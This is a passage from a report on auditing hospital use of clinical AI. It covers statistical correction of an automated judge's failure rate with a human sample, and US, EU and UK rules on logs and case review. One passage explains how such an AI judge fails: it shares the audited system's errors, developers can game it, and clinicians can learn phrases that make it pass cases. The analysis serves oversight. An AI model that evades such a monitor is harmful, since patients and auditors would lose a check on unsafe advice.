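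A hospital can reduce the overlap by giving the judge evidence that the advising system didn't have, such as a later pathology result. The hospital can check log times without a language model.

### Correcting the machine's figure with a human sample

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. In an audit, these examples can be a random sample of cases that adjudicators assess without seeing the machine's verdicts.

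Suppose the machine flags 3.0% of a hospital's 50,000 cases. Adjudicators review a random 500 and find failures in 10 of them, or 2.0%. The machine flagged 16 of the same 500, or 3.2%. It therefore overstated the failure rate by 1.2 percentage points in the sample, and because the sample is random, it probably did so by about as much overall:

**corrected rate = machine's rate on all cases − (machine's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)**

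This gives 3.0 − (3.2 − 2.0), or 1.8%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It works even if the judge shares most of its errors with the audited system, as long as the adjudicators don't share them.

How precise the corrected rate is depends on whether the machine and the adjudicators flag the same cases. The totals of 16 and 10 are compatible with very different degrees of overlap:

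| Human-found failures that the machine also flagged | Cases on which they disagree | Corrected rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8% | ±1.0 points |
| 8 of 10 | 10 | 1.8% | ±1.2 points |
| 5 of 10 | 16 | 1.8% | ±1.6 points |

The human sample alone gives an estimated failure rate of 2.0%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. If the machine flags all 10 failures the adjudicators found, it improves the estimate as much as about 300 extra human reviews would. If it flags 8, it adds nothing, and if it flags 5, the hospital would get a better estimate by ignoring it. As a rule of thumb, the machine makes the estimate more precise only if the number of cases on which it disagrees with the adjudicators is smaller than the number of failures they find.

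The correction fails if the adjudicators read only flagged cases, because they would find the machine's false alarms but none of its misses. The adjudicators' own errors also remain in the corrected rate, and these can be large when failures are rare. The correction applies only to the overall rate, which could be right even if the machine flags too many cases on day shifts and too few at night. A hospital that wants a separate figure for nights therefore needs adjudicators to read a sample of night cases.

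### Whether machine review can replace human sampling

Machine review is much better at finding individual failures. If half of the 1,500 flags in the example are right, adjudicators who read those files will find about 750 failures, compared with about 30 in 1,500 random files. The machine can also flag a case while the patient is still in hospital.

Reviewing every case should also deter careless work. If a machine reviewed every case and still detected only half of the skipped checks, the doctor in the earlier retraining example would lose an average of one hour for each check she skipped, instead of 1.2 minutes. But if the machine wrongly flagged even 1% of proper checks, a careful doctor with 5,000 cases a year would be flagged 50 times, so a person should confirm each flag before it has consequences.

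Supporters of replacement can also point out that human reviewers are not a reliable standard. When two clinicians each reviewed the same 25 cases for CliniCARE-Bench, they agreed on 80% of them, and the AI-made reference answers were closer to each clinician's answers than the clinicians' answers were to each other. This evidence is weaker because both clinicians had read the AI reports first.

The main argument against replacement is that nobody can tell from the automated judge's verdicts alone how many failures it misses. If an update to the audited system introduces an error that the judge also makes, the number of flags will stay the same or even fall. Developers can also game a fixed judge, as with the weak grader described earlier, and clinicians can learn which phrases in a note lead it to pass a case. Only someone who reviews the cases independently can detect either problem.

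Some form of machine review is already in routine use. Penda Health's tool, for example, reviews clinicians' work, though not another AI system's advice. Physicians who reviewed a random sample of visits found diagnostic errors in some that the tool had marked green.

Most monitoring in radiology still consists of people reviewing small samples by hand, according to the Stanford policy brief. The Stanford monitor's published results come from stored scans. In the UK, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested the feasibility of a monitoring service in simulation.

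A hospital that adopts machine review can reasonably cut back on human reading, but people should still read a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. The hospital also needs a fresh sample whenever the judge or the audited software is updated, because the old correction may no longer apply.

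## What law and accreditation accept as evidence

Hospitals that review a random sample of their AI cases mostly do so by choice. As of December 2026, the main rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover whether a clinician can check the AI's advice, but seldom require evidence that she did. Each set of rules can be assessed by whether it requires cases to be chosen at random for review, reviews to be unannounced, signatures to be tested against logs, and the facts to be collected and judged by different people.

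### The FDA and advice that a clinician can check

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
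3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The conditions come from a statute, but the FDA's reading of them isn't binding. Imaging tools fail the first condition, so hip fracture software is a device. Deterioration alerts probably fail the fourth, because the FDA doubts that anyone facing an urgent decision has time to review the basis of the advice. A language model that comments on a doctor's notes can meet all four if the decision isn't urgent. It then falls outside the FDA's device rules, even though free-text advice is the hardest kind to audit.

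"Independent review" here means the clinician's own check, not an audit. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Some developers may need to test whether users understand this information. The developer supplies this evidence, and none of it has to come from a hospital's own cases.

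The FDA links over-reliance mainly to lack of time. But the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Software can therefore meet the fourth condition even if the doctors who use it rarely check its advice.

If the software is a medical device, US hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, but this incident reporting is not a form of case review.

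The FDA may soon rely more on evidence from hospitals. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering an evaluation similar to physician credentialing. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper creates no new duties. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

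Patients would benefit from that trade only if the monitoring can find failures, which override rates alone can't do.

### Certified health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

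Under the rules that are about to end, a developer who supplies a predictive tool with certified software has to provide a "model card" for the tool and follow certain risk-management practices. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists the card's contents, which include the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation.

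ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October, drops both duties. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from some provisions that follow on 1 January. ONC argued in its proposal that nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

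Auditors have more use for a model card than doctors, who have little time to read one during a shift. If the card discloses that the software performs badly on deformed bone, the auditor knows to draw extra cases from patients with that condition. After December, a hospital that wants this information will have to demand it in its contract, unless another law requires the developer to provide it.

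ONC also ends the requirement that developers submit plans for testing certified products in real use. Developers will have to report test results only for certain data-exchange interfaces.

ONC's final HTI-5 rule still requires certified software to record who accessed or changed a patient's record and when, and to protect that log from alteration. This requirement matters most to an auditor. The proposed rule would have removed it along with ONC's other privacy and security criteria, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the final rule kept them all. In total, ONC removed 14 of its 60 criteria, after proposing to remove 34.

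This log is meant to catch people who look at records without a good reason. It doesn't have to include the AI result on the doctor's screen, or how long an X-ray stayed open in a separate image viewer. If the allegations against eClinicalWorks are true, certification doesn't guarantee that the log is accurate.

### Voluntary schemes and a law in Texas

The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The seven parts of the guidance cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. The guidance recommends "blinded" reporting, which means hiding which hospital filed a report, not hiding facts from an adjudicator.

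The guidance is voluntary. It recommends that hospitals monitor their AI tools but doesn't prescribe random case review or comparing signatures with logs. The Joint Commission's AI certificate is also voluntary. The commission's inspectors already arrive unannounced for ordinary inspections and could ask to see last week's AI cases, but they would need a standard specifying what to look for.

URAC, another US accreditor, has its own AI programme. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an account by an organisation that went through it, calls it health care's first AI accreditation and says it covers the governance of AI in workflows and decisions. But a hospital can have a committee, a policy and a named owner for each tool while its doctors sign off on the tools' output without checking it. Anyone relying on the accreditation as evidence of clinical review should ask URAC whether its reviewers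 read patient cases and who picks the cases.

Texas goes further in one respect by requiring the review itself. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, following the state medical board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

The law doesn't specify how to show that the review took place. It doesn't require a log of what the reviewer opened or a check of sample cases. A signed note is the easiest evidence to produce if a regulator asks, but studies of emergency doctors and surgical checklists have found that signed records often list things that observers couldn't confirm.

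### The EU's AI Act

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, describe how the Act adds duties to existing EU device law. Four of these matter most for audits:

- Articles 12 and 19 require a high-risk system to log events automatically, and its developer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
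- Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

Khan and Saeed read Article 12 as calling for records of model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions and overrides. Such a log would help an auditor, but the article is less specific. It requires the system to record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system. It lists particular entries, including who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For a hip X-ray, a developer could argue that a log of the software's outputs is enough, and the doctor's viewing times may be stored in another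 company's product anyway.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance by name, which is unusual in a law, but as with the FDA's fourth condition, a developer can comply just by making oversight possible. Article 26 requires the hospital to appoint a competent overseer, but neither article requires anyone to check 300 cases to find out whether the oversight took place.

EU device law requires notified bodies, the private bodies that certify most medical devices, to audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. The auditors visit the developer's premises and examine its quality system, which could expose a developer that games its own tests. They don't check how doctors in a hospital use the product. National authorities can inspect hospitals without warning where necessary, but they have no duty to do so regularly.

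### December 2027 or August 2028

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. For medical devices, these duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include both EU laws on medical devices. A medical device falls under the later date if it needs assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, negotiators considered moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements would not have applied directly, but the final text left them where they were. Some health software can still fall under the earlier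 date, such as systems that assess emergency calls, which are listed in Annex III.

The postponement covers the duties on logs, oversight and hospitals, which are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in another chapter, so its date didn't formally move. In practice this probably makes no difference, because the article that classifies a device as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. Until August 2028, developers still have to monitor their devices after sale under the older device laws.

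Even then, the Act will apply to a device already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, so many products will be exempt at first. A hospital that buys fracture software in 2027 could still be using it in 2032 without the logs that the Act requires of new products, if the developer makes only minor updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but the regulation doesn't make clear whether that includes public hospitals.

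The European Commission could also reduce the duties before they apply, because the regulation lets it limit particular requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection.

### How long the logs last

Six months of logs is not enough for a yearly audit or for lawsuits, which are often filed even later. If an auditor draws 300 random cases from the past year and the hospital has deleted every log older than six months, about 150 of the cases will have no log.

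The six months are a minimum, and the Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose. A hospital can use its audit schedule to work out how long to keep its logs. If it audits once a year and the work takes three months, it has to keep them for at least 15 months, or it will delete the logs of the year's first cases before anyone reads them.

In the United States, federal security rules require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. Hospitals must keep the required documentation for six years, but the rules don't clearly state whether this includes the raw activity log. Cautious hospitals keep the log for six years too. British device rules set retention periods for manufacturers' surveillance records, but not for a hospital's log of what its doctors opened.

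### The United Kingdom

British law gives manufacturers the main duty to monitor devices after sale. Regulations in force since June 2025 require them to run a surveillance system, in proportion to the device's risk, for as long as the device is in use. (The Royal College of Radiologists gives the starting date as October 2024, but the government didn't make the regulations until that December.)

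Since October 2024, hospitals have had a narrower legal duty to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory lists the company, the brand, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went into use. The college suggests including other AI devices, since the law leaves out ultrasound and MRI.

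The inventory gives only the year of an update, so it may not show which version handled a particular case. It can also miss the change that caused a problem. The college describes a hospital where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The hospital fixed this by recalibrating the AI's threshold for the upgraded system. Because the upgrade was to the imaging equipment, an inventory of AI versions alone would not have shown it.

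The college's guidance goes further than the law, but departments don't have to follow it. It recommends regular audits, with an expert radiologist to settle cases in which the AI and the original report disagree. It also recommends monitoring whether all users work with the AI as intended, but its detailed example mostly measures the software. The example's main check on people is whether emergency doctors had noted a collapsed lung before the radiologist's report arrived. This can show whether the AI helps them find more cases, but not whether they looked at the X-ray themselves.

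The college also provides a list of questions for suppliers, which may be the most useful part for a hospital that wants to audit its doctors. They include whether the supplier supports local audits and whether its platform provides usage logs. A hospital can get both into the contract before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Random case review | No warning | Signatures tested against logs | Separate observer and adjudicator |
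|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | No | No | No | No |
| ONC certification | No | No | No, but software must log access | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No | No | No | No |
| Texas law | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | No | No | No, but hospitals must keep logs | No |
| EU device law | No | Yes, for visits to developers | No | No |
| UK device and radiation rules | No | No | No | No |
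| Royal College of Radiologists guidance | Regular audits, with the sample left to each department | No | No | An expert settles disagreements, but need not be separate or blinded |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Monthly review of 5% to 10%, not necessarily random | No | No | No |

Utah's agreement comes closest to requiring case review, but it covers only one company's product. Some of the other rules provide material an auditor can use, especially the access logs in certified US software. Where the table has a "no", the rules don't require the practice, but none of them prevents a hospital from adopting it.

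### The case for light duties

Cost is the most common argument against stronger rules. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the US health department expects ONC's new rule as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, but its letter accepts that rules can be too weak as well as too strict. EU lawmakers justified the postponement partly on the grounds that technical standards had arrived late, making compliance more expensive than expected. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that the device industry had asked for the delay.

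This argument is stronger for small hospitals. An audit of 300 cases takes about 125 hours of staff time, whatever the hospital's size. That is about two seconds per case for a hospital with 200,000 AI cases a year, but almost four minutes per case for one with 2,000, which could be more time than the software saves. A uniform rule might lead small hospitals to give up tools that help their patients.

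Records also create liability. If a log shows that a doctor signed 40 recommendations in six minutes, a patient's lawyer can use it against her and the hospital, even if the care was sound. US law keeps some internal safety reviews out of court, but generally not original records such as the log. A hospital's lawyers may therefore advise it to log no more than it has to, and to avoid an audit that would document problems it can't afford to fix.

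This risk is real, but the same log can also help a doctor by showing that she opened both views and studied them for two minutes, which is better evidence than her memory three years later. Lawmakers could also keep the auditor's verdicts out of court but allow the log as evidence. Hospitals would then have less reason to avoid audits, and patients would keep access to the facts.

### The case for stronger duties

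Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and US federal rules, and found gaps in surveillance after deployment, protection against bias, accountability, and hospitals' capacity to govern AI. A new duty to check AI would most burden the hospitals that lack the staff to do it, but patients at those hospitals are also the most exposed to unchecked errors.

Voluntary schemes are unlikely to reach those hospitals, and honest auditing can put a hospital at a disadvantage. Suppose one hospital audits itself and reports that doctors skipped the review in 30% of cases, while its neighbour does no audit. The first hospital gets bad press, although the second may be worse. If every hospital had to publish a figure measured the same way, an honest hospital would lose nothing by reporting.

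Sharing an outside auditor would reduce the burden on small hospitals. Khan and Saeed propose similar help for small developers under the EU's rules, through shared templates, shared test data and lower fees. They oppose exempting these developers because this would create two standards of safety. If ten hospitals use the same software and the auditor draws 300 cases across the group, each hospital needs about 12 hours of staff time a year. The sample would reveal common failures in the software and in how doctors use it, but 30 cases per hospital are too few to rank the hospitals.

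Even a stronger legal duty to review the AI's advice can produce little more than paperwork if doctors only have to attest that they did so. Some would probably sign without evidence to support it, as some did to receive the US incentive payments for health-record software. Texas could make its existing rule testable by also requiring hospitals to produce, for any case an outside auditor picks, the log of what the doctor opened before signing.
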